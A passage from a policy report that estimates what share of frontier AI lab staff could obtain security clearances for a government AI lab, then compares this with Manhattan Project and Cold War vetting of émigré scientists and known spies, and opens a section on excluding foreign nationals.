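Cleared staff could not readily replace the researchers who decide how to train the next model. These researchers choose the data, design the training tasks, and notice early when an expensive training run is going wrong. Much of what they know comes from failed experiments that labs never publish. A good cleared engineer could probably learn this in a year or two of working with them, but a lab staffed only from the cleared population would have few people to teach it.

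Sella Nevo, who led a RAND study on protecting AI models, told AI Frontiers that the strictest security rules would affect only small groups working directly on the frontier models. Requiring clearances only for those groups would reduce the number of cleared staff the lab needs, but the groups need the experience that is rarest among people who already have clearances.

### Cleared teams inside frontier labs

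Frontier labs already have some cleared employees. When OpenAI agreed in February 2026 to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks, it said cleared engineers and safety researchers would take part. The labs don't publish how many cleared employees they have. A company that only installs and supports finished models might need a few dozen.

Labs have also recruited from the intelligence agencies, mainly to protect themselves from spies. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes a November Financial Times report that OpenAI had hired from the CIA and that Anthropic had recruited intelligence staff for "internal risk" jobs monitoring its employees. OpenAI's head of corporate security, Aristedes Mahairas, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and Paul Nakasone, a former director of the NSA, sits on OpenAI's board. Anthropic has a national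 security advisory council whose members include David Cohen, who was twice a deputy director of the CIA.

People who already hold clearances could help a lab set up classified work quickly, because they know how to run secure buildings and deal with the agencies that grant clearances. They don't train models, so they add little to the supply of cleared researchers.

The few model researchers at these companies who hold clearances would be the most valuable recruits for an agency-run lab. Hiring them away would weaken the companies' classified work, which the government also depends on.

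### Whether AI could replace the missing staff

AI now writes most of the code at leading labs and does a growing share of their research, so a government AI lab might not need as many people as a frontier lab employed a few years ago. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's October 2026 IPO filing as a plan to "close the loop" by having AI build better AI. He says the company expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. If Anthropic succeeds, the shortage of cleared researchers could matter much less within a few years.

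AI's effect on staffing depends on which work it takes over first. Suppose a lab would otherwise need 800 engineers and 200 people to direct research. If AI lets each engineer do the work of four, and each research leader the work of two, the lab needs 200 engineers and 100 leaders. Total staff falls from 1,000 to 300, but leaders, who are the hardest people to find with clearances, rise from a fifth of the staff to a third. The cleared population could easily supply the 200 engineers, but it would have trouble supplying the 100 leaders unless AI also became good at choosing research directions.

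Anthropic spends $1.2 million a year on each employee, and its certified applications for H-1B workers rose nearly sixfold in a year. This suggests that frontier labs still depend heavily on people, but there are other possible explanations. A company might spend this much on each employee because AI makes its best people more productive, even if it needs fewer people for each project. It might also be hiring mostly to serve more customers.

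A closed lab would also need a copy of an AI model on its own network, because its staff could not send classified code to a model on a company's ordinary servers. If companies supplied only their public models, the lab's engineers would have weaker tools than the companies' own staff, who also use unreleased models. A lab that began inside a frontier company would have the unreleased models from the start.

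Cleared people would still have to check the AI's work, especially changes to the lab's security systems. A team of 300 with good AI tools might match what a frontier lab could do with 1,000 people before it had such tools. But it would compete with companies that have the same tools and several times as many experienced researchers.

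## Estimating what share of current lab staff could be cleared

Few people with clearances have trained large models, so a government AI lab would probably have to draw on the staff of existing frontier labs. The clearable share is the fraction of a lab's current staff who could hold the required clearance by a given date and would accept its conditions. With plausible but partly invented inputs, it comes to about a third at the start. The estimate ranges from 16% to 60%, mainly because nobody seems to have measured how many AI researchers would agree to apply for a clearance.

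### Published estimates

Nobody appears to have published an estimate, with a stated method, of what share of current lab staff could be cleared. The closest figures are about birthplace. For *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) interviewed more than 100 specialists about how a government-backed AI project might work. They quote a senior researcher at a frontier lab as saying that "well over 50%" of frontier lab researchers are foreign-born. This agrees with the range estimated earlier from other sources, but it is one person's impression and doesn't separate citizens from noncitizens.

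AI Frontiers warns that it might be impossible to complete background checks on "a large fraction" of the people such a project would want to hire. It cites MacroPolo's worldwide figure for the Chinese share of top researchers, although the share at American institutions is lower. Some Chinese-born researchers in the United States are now citizens, and others have no close family left in China. The statistic therefore doesn't establish that a large fraction couldn't be checked, although that may still be true.

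LawAI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) concludes that existing hiring and clearance procedures could not bring outside AI experts into government fast enough in a crisis. A lab would also need to know how many people would eventually qualify.

### The calculation

The clearable share can be built up from the status groups described earlier. For each group:

contribution = share of staff × fraction who are citizens by the chosen date × fraction who would pass adjudication × fraction willing to apply and accept the conditions

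Adding the contributions gives the clearable share. The inputs in this table are illustrative.

| Group | Share of staff | Would pass | Willing | Contribution at the start | Contribution once all permanent residents naturalize |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens by birth | 35% | 95% | 70% | 23.3% | 23.3% |
| Naturalized citizens | 15% | 80% | 70% | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| Permanent residents | 20% | 80% | 70% | 0 | 11.2% |
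| Visa holders | 30% | 80% | 70% | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100% | | | About 32% | About 43% |

Half of the staff are not citizens, so the clearable share at the start could not exceed 50% even if every citizen applied and passed. That mix is at the pessimistic end of the earlier estimates. The example lab with 1,000 technical staff had 350 citizens by birth and 215 naturalized citizens, and its clearable share would be 35% with the same pass rates and willingness to apply.

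The rise from 32% to 43% would take years. If the permanent residents got their green cards at an even rate over the past five years, half of them could be citizens by autumn 2029, which would bring the share to 37%, and the rest by spring 2032. Each would then wait about eight months for a Top Secret decision. The 43% figure is optimistic for 2032 because it assumes that they all stay at the lab and want to naturalize.

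Multiplying the pass rate by willingness also assumes that the two are unrelated, which is probably wrong because people who expect a refusal are less likely to apply. Take 100 naturalized citizens, of whom 80 would pass and 70 are willing. The formula gives 56 cleared staff. If all 20 who would fail were among the unwilling, the lab would get 70, and if none were, it would get 50. Across the whole lab, the estimated share of staff who could be cleared would stay between 30% and 35%.

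### Evidence for the pass rates

No one publishes a reliable pass rate for clearance applicants. Jones's *Security Clearance Denial Rates* collects the available figures. In fiscal 2021 the Pentagon's main adjudication office closed 836,461 cases and denied or revoked 1,810, or 0.22%. But that total mixes new applicants with existing clearance holders and includes cases that weren't about clearances. In fiscal 2015, the last year for which ODNI named agencies, the CIA denied 8.5% of applicants, the NSA 6.1% and the FBI 0.1%. The FBI's rate was low partly because the FBI could drop people before the clearance stage without counting them as denials.

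A 95% pass rate for citizens by birth is therefore reasonable for a lab that does intelligence work, and perhaps too low for one that needs only Secret clearances from the Pentagon. The records behind such figures are poor. In one quarter of 2024, an intelligence agency reported deciding 839 Top Secret cases for contractors, but auditors found only 142.

Lab staff who were denied clearances would probably be denied for different reasons than ordinary applicants. Of 486 denials to contractors' staff in 2017, 378 cited money problems and only 33 cited foreign influence. Well-paid AI engineers are less likely to have unpaid debts but more likely to have parents abroad.

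No direct evidence supports the 80% rate for foreign-born staff, but a rough check is possible. About a third of the foreign-born or foreign-educated researchers in CSET's study came from China. If officials refused half the applicants with Chinese backgrounds and 5% of the others, 80% would pass. In MacroPolo's data, about 60% of the foreign-trained researchers in the United States had first degrees from China. With that mix, only 68% would pass. The true rate could be higher if many of these researchers' parents have died or moved to America.

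### A low case and a high case

The low case keeps the same staff mix because that mix already has the lowest share of citizens in the earlier ranges. In the high case, 70% of the lab's staff are citizens.

| | Low | Illustrative | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens by birth | 35% | 35% | 45% |
| Naturalized citizens | 15% | 15% | 25% |
| Permanent residents | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Visa holders | 30% | 30% | 10% |
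| Pass rate, citizens by birth | 90% | 95% | 98% |
| Pass rate, foreign-born | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Willing | 40% | 70% | 90% |
| Clearable share at the start | 16% | 32% | 60% |
| Clearable share once all permanent residents naturalize | 21% | 43% | 76% |

Changing one input at a time, with the others at their illustrative values, gives these results:

| Input | Range tried | Clearable share at the start |
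|---|---|---|
| Willingness | 40–90% | 18–41% |
| Citizens' share of staff | 50–70% | 32–44% |
| Pass rate, foreign-born | 60–90% | 30–33% |
| Pass rate, citizens by birth | 90–98% | 30–32% |

The estimate depends most on staff willingness, which has the least evidence behind it, and next on the share of staff who are citizens. How strictly officials judge foreign relatives hardly affects the total at first because naturalized citizens are a small part of the staff, although it could end the classified careers of the people concerned. It would matter more later as noncitizens naturalized. If every noncitizen at the lab eventually did, raising the foreign-born pass rate from 60% to 90% would lift the clearable share from 51% to 64%.

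### Who would accept the conditions

There seems to be no survey of whether frontier lab staff would apply for a clearance. The 70% is a guess, but it could easily result from several conditions that each put off a few people. If staff had to accept five conditions, covering drugs, travel, publication, pay and work for the state, and each independently put off 7% of them, about 70% would accept all five (0.93^5). If each condition put off 2%, about 90% would accept all five, and if each put off 17%, about 40% would. In practice, the same people might object to several conditions, which would make the share who accept all five higher.

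California lets adults use marijuana, but federal law forbids agencies to clear anyone who uses a controlled substance unlawfully, regardless of state law. According to ClearanceJobs, most people refused over drugs had either failed to disclose their use or said they would continue because their state allowed it. An engineer who stops and discloses past use therefore has a good chance of being cleared, so the rule mainly excludes people who are unwilling to do so. Jones notes that DCSA can also grant a conditional clearance to some people with drug or debt problems, but that program doesn't cover foreign influence.

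Needing approval for private trips abroad would matter much more to an engineer whose parents live in Delhi than to one whose parents live in Ohio. Both would also have to accept continuous vetting. *The Personnel Vetting Process*, by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, lists foreign travel and suspicious financial activity among the things this vetting covers, and says it requires a new questionnaire every five years. If 70% of citizens by birth but only half of naturalized citizens were willing to accept these conditions, the illustrative result would fall from 32% to 29%.

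A government AI lab might restrict its staff much more than an ordinary clearance does. Harris and Harris say proper security for such a project would include surveillance of staff communications and inspections of personal phones and laptops. Even Nevo, who expects the strictest rules to apply only to small groups, told AI Frontiers that most staff would dislike the isolation involved.

Frontier labs already keep many results secret, so limits on publication would be a smaller change for their staff than for professors. But people with SCI access agree to submit any writing that might contain SCI for government review, and this duty lasts for life. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's profits from a book he had published without submitting it for review, even though the government conceded for the purposes of the case that the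 book revealed no secrets. A researcher who plans to return to a university might not want to accept this duty.

Pay would deter many people from joining an agency-run lab but hardly anyone from joining a private one. Owning shares could also be a problem at an agency, because conflict-of-interest law generally bars federal employees from working on matters that affect companies they own stock in. A researcher who had left OpenAI with millions of dollars in shares might have to sell them, get a waiver or stay out of decisions about OpenAI's contracts.

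Some staff would object to working for the military or intelligence agencies at all. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyze drone footage, and Google let the contract lapse. Only about a dozen people reportedly resigned. Staff opposition can therefore change a company's policy, but the number of signatures is poor evidence of how many people would leave over classified work.

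Harris and Harris are more optimistic about recruitment. They suspect that many of the best researchers would accept a remote site and close surveillance because they see their work as a calling and would not want to be left out. They base this on conversations with lab insiders, who may be more committed than their colleagues.

The number of staff willing to accept the conditions would also depend heavily on where else they could work. If only one company came under government rules, its researchers could move to a nearby rival and keep their salaries and privacy. If every American frontier lab came under the same rules, those who refused would have to change fields, go abroad or take unclassified work, so more of them would probably accept the conditions, though perhaps reluctantly.

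Labs may start asking their staff similar questions even without a government project. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes that vetting at AI companies cover finances, foreign contacts, criminal history, drug use and social media. It also suggests exploring ways to extend parts of the clearance system to private employment. Employees who had already accepted such vetting would give up less by applying for a clearance.

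A lab could replace the 70% with real data by surveying its staff anonymously about each condition. Investigating named employees in advance would be harder. According to Just Security, state law requires a California employer that uses an outside firm's investigative report to disclose the inquiry, get written permission and let the employee request a copy. An anonymous survey avoids those requirements, but employees might give different answers once their jobs depended on them.

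### When a headcount misleads

A lab where 32% of staff could be cleared could do far less than a third of its current work if the people it lost included everyone who knew how to do something essential.

The share of staff who could be cleared doesn't measure how hard the others would be to replace. Suppose a team of eight trains a lab's newest model. Six are citizens who would pass a clearance investigation and accept the conditions, so the clearable share is 75%. The other two, an Iranian with a green card and a Canadian on an O-1 visa, developed the method that keeps a long training run stable. When the run starts to go wrong, only they can tell whether to wait, change a setting or return to an earlier saved copy. If officials restrict the run to cleared staff, the remaining six can start it but may not be able to finish it. If the two had instead maintained routine testing software,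 the clearable share would still be 75%, but the lab could replace them fairly easily.

The risk of losing methods is large even if knowledge is spread at random among staff. If 32% of staff can be cleared, the classified project has a 68% chance of losing a method that only one person knows. If three people know it, the chance that none can be cleared is still 32% (0.683 × 0.683 × 0.683). A lab that depended on ten such methods, with three experts each, would lose about three on average and have only a 2% chance of keeping all ten. If 60% of staff could be cleared, as in the high case, the chance of keeping all ten would be about 50%.

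Real teams may be more fragile than that. Harris and Harris complain that AI researchers recommend and hire people through their social networks, so three experts on one method might come from the same research group in Beijing, and officials might refuse them all clearance for similar reasons. The few people a lab most depends on may also be more likely than average to come from abroad, as Meta's first star recruits did, though senior immigrants have had longer to become citizens.

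Some knowledge is easy to pass on before a closure. Researchers told Harris and Harris that certain insights could make training ten times more efficient and that one expert could explain them to another in ten minutes. Harris and Harris present this as an espionage risk, but it also means that a foreign researcher could teach such an insight to a cleared colleague before losing access. Recognizing a failing training run or coming up with the next insight would take longer than ten minutes to teach.

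A handover also requires advance notice. When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, the company's foreign staff lost access the same evening. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* quotes one person who warned that a blunt restriction on foreign nationals could "fracture teams" and make software flaws slower to fix.

Before agreeing to classify anything, a lab could list its essential methods and count how many people who know each one could get a clearance and would accept it. If there are none for a method, the lab could have its experts train a clearable colleague before they lose access, or leave that work unclassified until someone else can do it.

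## How the Manhattan Project and early Cold War programs used émigré scientists

The Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb program of the Second World War, depended on people whom ordinary security rules would have excluded. Many of its leading physicists were refugees from Germany, Italy and Hungary, and some were not yet American citizens. Officials admitted them case by case, as exceptions. Four known spies worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, and three of them were born in the United States.

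Advocates of admitting more foreign talent often cite this history. *STEMming the Crisis* (Hoff and Kessler, 2024) names Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi as examples. Einstein's 1939 letter to President Franklin Roosevelt helped start government research on uranium, but he is a poor precedent for a secret laboratory because the Army refused to clear him in 1940 and he never worked on the bomb. Fermi did work on it, after the Army had kept him at a distance for two years.

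### How refugees got in

*An Administrative History of Personnel Security Programs in the Atomic Energy Commission* (Wulf, 1976) reports that the Civil Service Commission told agencies not to employ aliens, and that federal employees had to swear they were citizens before they could be paid. But most of the Manhattan Project's scientists worked for universities under government contracts. For contractors, a 1940 law required written consent from the head of the department concerned before a foreigner could see classified work. The Army and Navy could therefore admit foreign scientists, but were reluctant to do so.

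Fermi arrived from Italy in January 1939. In September 1940 Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research, was withholding information from Fermi while Bush waited for the Army's opinion, according to letters quoted in *Bringing Fermi in on the Bomb (1943)* (Wellerstein, 2012). After "a good deal of protest" the Army cleared Fermi for a small part of the work at Columbia University, in a subordinate role. In 1941 he could travel only to five named places, on permits that lasted 90 days.

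When the United States went to war with Italy that December, Fermi became an enemy alien. He remained one until October 1942, when the government stopped applying the label to Italians. Bush got him full clearance late that year, around the time Fermi started the world's first nuclear reactor in Chicago. In April 1943, while still an Italian citizen, he took part in the opening conferences at Los Alamos, where scientists discussed the design of the bomb. He became an American citizen in July 1944.

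Bush used Fermi's case to argue that the bomb project needed its own clearance system, separate from those of the Army and Navy. He expected similar trouble over two Americans, J. Robert Oppenheimer and Arthur Compton, because of political petitions they had signed. General Leslie Groves, who took charge of the project in September 1942, therefore had unusual freedom to decide whom to trust. His officers made extra checks on scientists who had recently come from abroad, especially from Axis-controlled countries, and weighed the risk against what each person could contribute. Groves later explained that "speed of accomplishment was paramount," according to the National Counterintelligence Center's history *Security and the Manhattan Project*.

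Hans Bethe and Edward Teller were simpler cases because both had become citizens in March 1941. But Bethe's father still lived in Germany, and Teller's parents and sister lived in Hungary, which was also at war with the United States. The Manhattan Project still put Bethe in charge of theoretical physics at Los Alamos. Today's clearance judges would probably require both men to meet the "very heavy burden" they impose on engineers with parents in China.

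Leo Szilard, a Hungarian, got the harshest treatment, although he had been among the first to call for secrecy, urging other physicists in 1939 to stop publishing research on chain reactions. He later argued openly with the Army about how it ran the project. In October 1942, Groves feared that Szilard might quit and drafted a letter asking the Attorney General to intern him as an enemy alien for the rest of the war. *The plot against Leo Szilard* (Wellerstein, 2015) reproduces the draft. Groves never sent it, which the Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard* attributes to a hasty telegram from Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory where Szilard worked.

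Szilard became a citizen in March 1943, but Army agents kept following him. That June, security officials recommended that they stop. Groves refused, "despite the barrenness of the results", arguing that one letter or phone call every three months would be enough to pass on vital information. In July 1945, while Szilard was circulating a petition against using the bomb on Japan, Groves wrote to Winston Churchill's science adviser seeking evidence against Szilard (*Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945*), but he never found any.

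Groves said he had kept Szilard on the payroll only for security reasons. In February 1942, when the Navy would not clear Compton, Bush had similarly argued that he preferred to hire a doubtful scientist and put him under oath "rather than to leave him entirely without control". This made sense for people who already understood the physics, since they would still have that knowledge if they were excluded.

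Groves made his boldest exception for Oppenheimer, an American born in New York. Oppenheimer had given money to Communist causes, and his wife and brother had belonged to the Communist Party. He took over Los Alamos in early 1943 with only an interim clearance. That June, an Army counterintelligence officer reported that he might still be connected with the party. In July, Groves ordered his officers to clear Oppenheimer without delay, regardless of the information they had on him, because he was "absolutely essential to the project."

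### The British Mission

Refugees whom the British had kept out of more secret work, such as radar, did much of Britain's own bomb research. Under an agreement that Roosevelt and Churchill signed in August 1943, British teams joined the American project, and nineteen people went to Los Alamos. Britain vetted them, and Groves accepted its assurances without reinvestigating each person.

Members had to be British citizens. Rudolf Peierls had been British since 1940, according to Kassimeris and Price's *‘What did you do to them Klaus?’* (2023), and Klaus Fuchs had naturalized in 1942. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spotlight* says that both men and Otto Frisch, an Austrian, became British overnight so that they could go, but that is roughly true only of Frisch.

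Joseph Rotblat would not give up his Polish citizenship because he planned to go home after the war and rebuild science teaching there, so his colleagues left Liverpool without him. Groves then made an exception, and Rotblat set out for Los Alamos in January 1944 as a citizen of neither Britain nor the United States. He left late that year, once it was clear that Germany had given up building a bomb. Army intelligence compiled a dossier describing him as a Soviet agent who planned to parachute into Poland with the project's secrets. Rotblat had alibis that refuted the allegation, and Physics Today's *Joseph Rotblat* calls the suspicion quite unjustified.

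The Army had less reason to notice Fuchs. The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs, atom spy*, a British catalogue entry for his security file, records that he had been a Communist in Germany before he fled to Britain in 1933. In 1941 Peierls wanted him for secret work in Birmingham, and officials first told Peierls to explain as little as possible to him. Peierls answered that Fuchs would be useless unless he knew what the work was for, and that there was "no half-way house" (quoted in Spartacus Educational's *Klaus Fuchs*). MI5, Britain's domestic security service, had concerns, but Peierls vouched for Fuchs and the government cleared him. *The Mysterious Affair at Peierls (Part 2)*, a post on the independent researcher's blog Coldspur, argues that Fuchs started work before that clearance was complete.

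According to a Soviet file, Fuchs began spying in August 1941. MI5's file gives the year as 1942. If the Soviet date is right, he was already a spy when he swore allegiance to Britain.

### Groves's compartments

Groves compartmentalized information to limit what any one person could reveal. His rule was that people should know everything they needed for their own jobs and nothing else. Plant managers split up blueprints and orders so that suppliers could not work out what they were for. In June 1943 Groves, Compton and Oppenheimer agreed on what information Chicago and Los Alamos could exchange. They named the people who could exchange it and excluded details of production reactors, weapons and schedules.

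Compartmentalization also made it easier to employ people Groves distrusted. Wellerstein notes that Groves kept several French scientists in the wider project but away from important information.

Los Alamos was more open internally. Oppenheimer gave written material to anyone who could work better with it, and he held a weekly colloquium on the laboratory's problems. Groves objected, and they compromised by admitting scientific staff and excluding technicians, according to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*. The openness helped physicists solve problems together, but it also let a scientist who was spying learn more than his own job required.

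Compartmentalization slowed the work, but how much is disputed. Szilard told Congress after the war that the United States could have had the bomb 18 months earlier without it. His estimate can't be tested, and he had quarreled with Groves for years. The physicist Edward Condon left Los Alamos after about a month, partly because he found the policy depressing. James Franck, a German-born physicist in Chicago, conceded that the officers had needed to be strict but thought the policy had wasted talent and time.

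### The spies at Los Alamos

Fuchs was one of four known spies at the wartime laboratory. The fourth, Oscar Seborer, became publicly known only in 2019, according to *Betrayal, treason, lies, and spies*, an article from Los Alamos (Gibson, 2025).

| Spy | Background | What he passed on | What went wrong with the vetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs, physicist | Born in Germany, naturalized in Britain | Detailed design of the plutonium bomb | Britain cleared him despite his Communist past, and Groves relied on Britain |
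| Theodore Hall, physicist | Born in New York | Data on the same design, which supported Fuchs's reports | He was 18 when hired, with little history to check |
| David Greenglass, Army machinist | Born in New York | Sketches of parts for the bomb's explosive charges | The Army posted him there despite his past in a Communist youth group |
| Oscar Seborer, Army technician | Born in New York | Not fully known | Not fully known |

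The plutonium bomb worked by implosion, in which explosives squeezed the plutonium until a chain reaction began. Fuchs helped develop that method and gave sketches of the bomb to a courier, Harry Gold, according to *Spies*, an archived Los Alamos history page. *Atomic Espionage* adds that he passed on early information about the hydrogen bomb. Fuchs had been spying since his time in Britain, but Hall passed on secrets from Los Alamos before he did, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets*.

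Historians at Los Alamos National Laboratory consider Fuchs by far the most damaging of the four. He knew as much as anyone about implosion, while Seborer had only a limited view of the project. This is some evidence that compartmentalization reduces the harm a junior spy can do. It could not have limited the harm from Fuchs much, because the most valuable secret was his own work.

The historian John Earl Haynes says in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spies* that the Soviets would eventually have built a bomb without espionage, but that spying made it much faster and cheaper. They learned which approaches had failed as well as which had worked.

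Security officers did catch some spies elsewhere, stopping leaks to the Soviets at laboratories in Berkeley and Chicago, where the suspects lost their jobs. One Chicago suspect was Clarence Hiskey, a chemist from Milwaukee. His former professors had told Army agents that he was "an out-and-out Red", according to The MIT Press Reader's *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy*, but he still got secret work. The Army called him up as a reserve officer and posted him to northern Canada and later the Pacific, where he could not easily pass on what he knew.

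The project's agents found none of the four spies at Los Alamos during the war. They handled about 100 suspected espionage cases and more than 1,500 leaks, most of them careless talk, according to FAS's *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014). An internal history written in 1944 claimed that prompt action had kept foreign spies from getting any substantial information. Aftergood (2014), in *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*, calls that belief mistaken.

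Decoded Soviet messages, rather than a clearance review, exposed Fuchs. MI5 had watched him for several months in 1947 but found nothing because he had paused contact with his handlers. In 1949, American codebreakers read wartime Soviet messages that pointed to him. *What's the Context?* (2020), a British government history, recounts that he confessed in January 1950 and that a British court sentenced him to 14 years in prison on March 1. His arrest led investigators to Gold and Greenglass.

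An American citizenship rule would have kept Fuchs out of Los Alamos but admitted three other spies, Hall, Greenglass and Seborer. It would also have excluded Peierls, Frisch and Rotblat, as well as Fermi until July 1944, when he became a citizen. Four spies are too few to show whether foreign-born staff were more likely to spy. In most of these cases, sympathy with the Soviet Union was a better warning sign than citizenship, but officials were willing to overlook it while the Soviets were allies.

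Wellerstein doubts that the Manhattan Project would have succeeded without its German, Hungarian and Italian scientists. He counts Fuchs among the important contributors, despite Fuchs's spying.

### Tighter rules after the war

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put the bomb program under a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission. It required the FBI to investigate a person's "character, associations, and loyalty" before the commission granted access to restricted data. According to Wulf, the commission treated all its own jobs as sensitive, so every employee needed a full investigation. The Act also ended most nuclear cooperation with Britain, even though British scientists had helped design the bomb. Congress passed the Act a few months after Alan Nunn May, a British-born physicist who had worked on the program in Canada, went to prison for spying.

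Fuchs's arrest strengthened the case against employing émigrés. Senator John Bricker said he had always opposed using foreign scientists on atomic projects and was now more certain. Britain responded less drastically, making vetting more intrusive, and MI5 intercepted the letters and phone calls of several of Fuchs's colleagues, including Peierls. But in November 1950 the government told Parliament that Harwell, its main atomic research center, still employed 13 naturalized citizens, including six former Germans (Hansard, 1950). Officials had checked the wartime refugees again for links with Communism.

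The United States was meanwhile recruiting scientists from its former enemy under Operation Paperclip. From 1945 onward, the military brought in more than 1,600 German and Austrian specialists, mostly to work on weapons and aircraft. President Harry Truman's 1946 policy excluded anyone who had been more than a nominal Nazi, but military officials got around it by having damaging security reports rewritten. Wernher von Braun, who led Germany's V-2 rocket program, had joined the Nazi Party and the SS, and prisoners had died building his rockets in an underground factory. He designed missiles for the US Army and became a citizen in 1955.

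Operation Paperclip shows how much the security standard depended on who the enemy was. By 1946 officials worried about Soviet spies, and former Nazis seemed unlikely to become spies for the Soviets. The Army also wanted these scientists' skills, and they might otherwise have worked for the Soviets.

Qian Xuesen was treated differently. He had come from China as a student in 1935, helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, and received a clearance during the war while still a Chinese citizen. In 1945 the Army sent him to Germany, where he questioned von Braun. He applied for American citizenship in 1949, the year the Communists took power in China. In June 1950 the government withdrew his clearance, alleging that he had belonged to the Communist Party in the late 1930s, which he denied.

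Qian Xuesen decided to leave for China. Officials seized his papers, detained him for about two weeks, and began deportation proceedings. But they refused to let him leave the country, because of what he knew about rockets. For five years he lived under restrictions in Los Angeles, able to teach but unable to do classified work. In September 1955 the government finally let him leave, during talks with China about Americans held there. He went on to lead China's missile program, which tested a missile with a live nuclear warhead in 1966.

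The government never published proof that Qian had spied. He might have returned to China anyway, since his father lived there. Delaying his departure only made his knowledge of particular American projects outdated. His ability to organize a rocket program was worth far more to China, and withdrawing his clearance did not diminish it.

Oppenheimer lost his clearance in 1954. The Atomic Energy Commission had approved him again in 1947 after reading the FBI's file, which covered most of the associations Groves had known about in 1943. By 1953 he had also advised against rushing to build a hydrogen bomb and had made enemies in Washington. After a hearing that lasted almost four weeks, a three-member board found him loyal but recommended, two to one, against restoring his clearance. The commission agreed, four to one. *HUAC and the Manhattan Project* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History,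 2016) cites his earlier Communist associations as the grounds. The commission's majority also cited defects in his character, including lies he had told security officers in 1943.

Groves testified that he did not regret clearing Oppenheimer during the war but would not do so under the law as it stood in 1954, because the clearance standard had changed more than the facts of the case. Oppenheimer died in 1967. In 2022 Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm annulled the Atomic Energy Commission's decision to revoke his clearance because the commission had broken its own rules.

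### How far the comparison holds

A government AI lab could copy some of this, but its position would differ from Groves's in several important ways.

During the war, Groves could have scientists followed and their mail read, restrict their travel, and assign them bodyguards. Fermi's bodyguard was an Army intelligence officer who had orders to hide that he spoke Italian. When officers suspected a man of military age, they could have him drafted and sent somewhere he could do no harm. These powers made it less risky to admit a scientist whose loyalty was in doubt. A peacetime lab could require staff to agree to monitoring, but it could not intern those who left.

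Bethe, Teller and Fermi became citizens under the ordinary five-year residence rule, Bethe and Teller about six years after they arrived and Fermi after five and a half. This looks fast only by today's standards, because they had no decade-long green card queue before the five years. The law restricted enemy nationals, who could continue toward citizenship only if they had declared their intention at least two years before the war. The National Archives' *Declaration of Intention for Enrico Fermi* (1939) shows that Fermi filed his on December 2, 1939, nine days before the deadline. Roosevelt then let other enemy nationals apply if a Justice Department investigation found them loyal, according to JTA's *Roosevelt Order Allows Enemy Aliens to Apply for Naturalization*. A president could not shorten today's queues so easily, because Congress sets the number of green cards.

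Most of the émigrés had fled Hitler or Mussolini and had strong personal reasons to want Germany defeated. Few Chinese researchers at American labs today are refugees. Many came to study or for a better job, and still have family and friends in China. But even during the war, hatred of the enemy did not reliably indicate loyalty to the United States. Klaus Fuchs was an anti-Nazi refugee, and he spied for the Soviet Union, which was then an American ally.

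A physicist who disliked the Army's rules could return to a university or do other war work, as Condon did, but no other American employer was building an atomic bomb. An AI researcher who disliked a government lab's rules could do similar work at any private lab that was not under them.

The British Mission shows the danger of trusting another government's vetting without knowing what it found, so a lab that relied on an ally's security assurance today would want to see any doubts in the file. The Szilard and Rotblat cases show that investigators can spend years on outspoken people and miss quiet ones. Qian's case is a reason to think, before taking away researchers' access, about where they will go.

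Groves's exceptions are harder to reproduce. He was responsible for both keeping the bomb secret and completing it, so he was also accountable for delays caused by refusing a clearance. Today's clearance adjudicators are not responsible for whether a project succeeds. A lab could use limited access authorizations as freely as Groves made exceptions only if someone responsible for the lab's results had the power to grant them.

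## Whether excluding foreign nationals makes a lab safer

A citizenship rule would have kept out the engineers in the two best-known insider cases at American AI companies. Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, stole trade secrets from Google. Prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi citizen, of bugging a conference room at OpenAI. But the rule would not stop Americans who spy or remote hackers, and it would probably exclude hundreds of honest people for every spy. Whether the rule is worthwhile depends mostly on how much damage one spy could do.

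### The argument from Chinese law

Supporters of exclusion usually begin with Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law, which requires Chinese organizations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with the state's intelligence work. They argue that a Chinese researcher could be pressured into helping Beijing even if she has no wish to. An intelligence officer can approach her at any time, and no independent Chinese court would back her if she refused. The officer can also threaten her parents in China, or stop her from leaving the country the next time she visits them.

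Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate intelligence committee, and 10 other Republican senators made this argument in a January 2026 letter to Energy Secretary Chris Wright. They warned that even scientists without apparent links to Beijing "can be compelled in one way or another by the regime" to hand over what they learn (quoted in The Washington Times, 2026). They thought vetting could not solve the problem, both because Chinese applicants could overwhelm the Energy Department's screeners and because the screeners could not tell which applicants had ties to the Communist Party and its 98 million members.

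A vetting investigation covers a person's past, so someone can pass it honestly and still come under pressure a year later.

The law itself probably matters less than its supporters suggest. Chinese officials could already pressure people before 2017, and their power over someone in California comes from her relatives and property in China and her future trips there. A naturalized American with parents in Nanjing faces the same pressure as a Chinese citizen with parents there, and much more than a Chinese citizen whose whole family lives in San Jose. The argument therefore supports examining people's foreign ties, as clearance adjudicators do, more than excluding everyone without a US passport, and it gives no reason to exclude Canadians.

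### The Pentagon's declaration on Anthropic

The Pentagon used the same argument against the frontier lab Anthropic in March 2026, during a dispute that began over military use of its Claude models. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use them for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. When the talks failed, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

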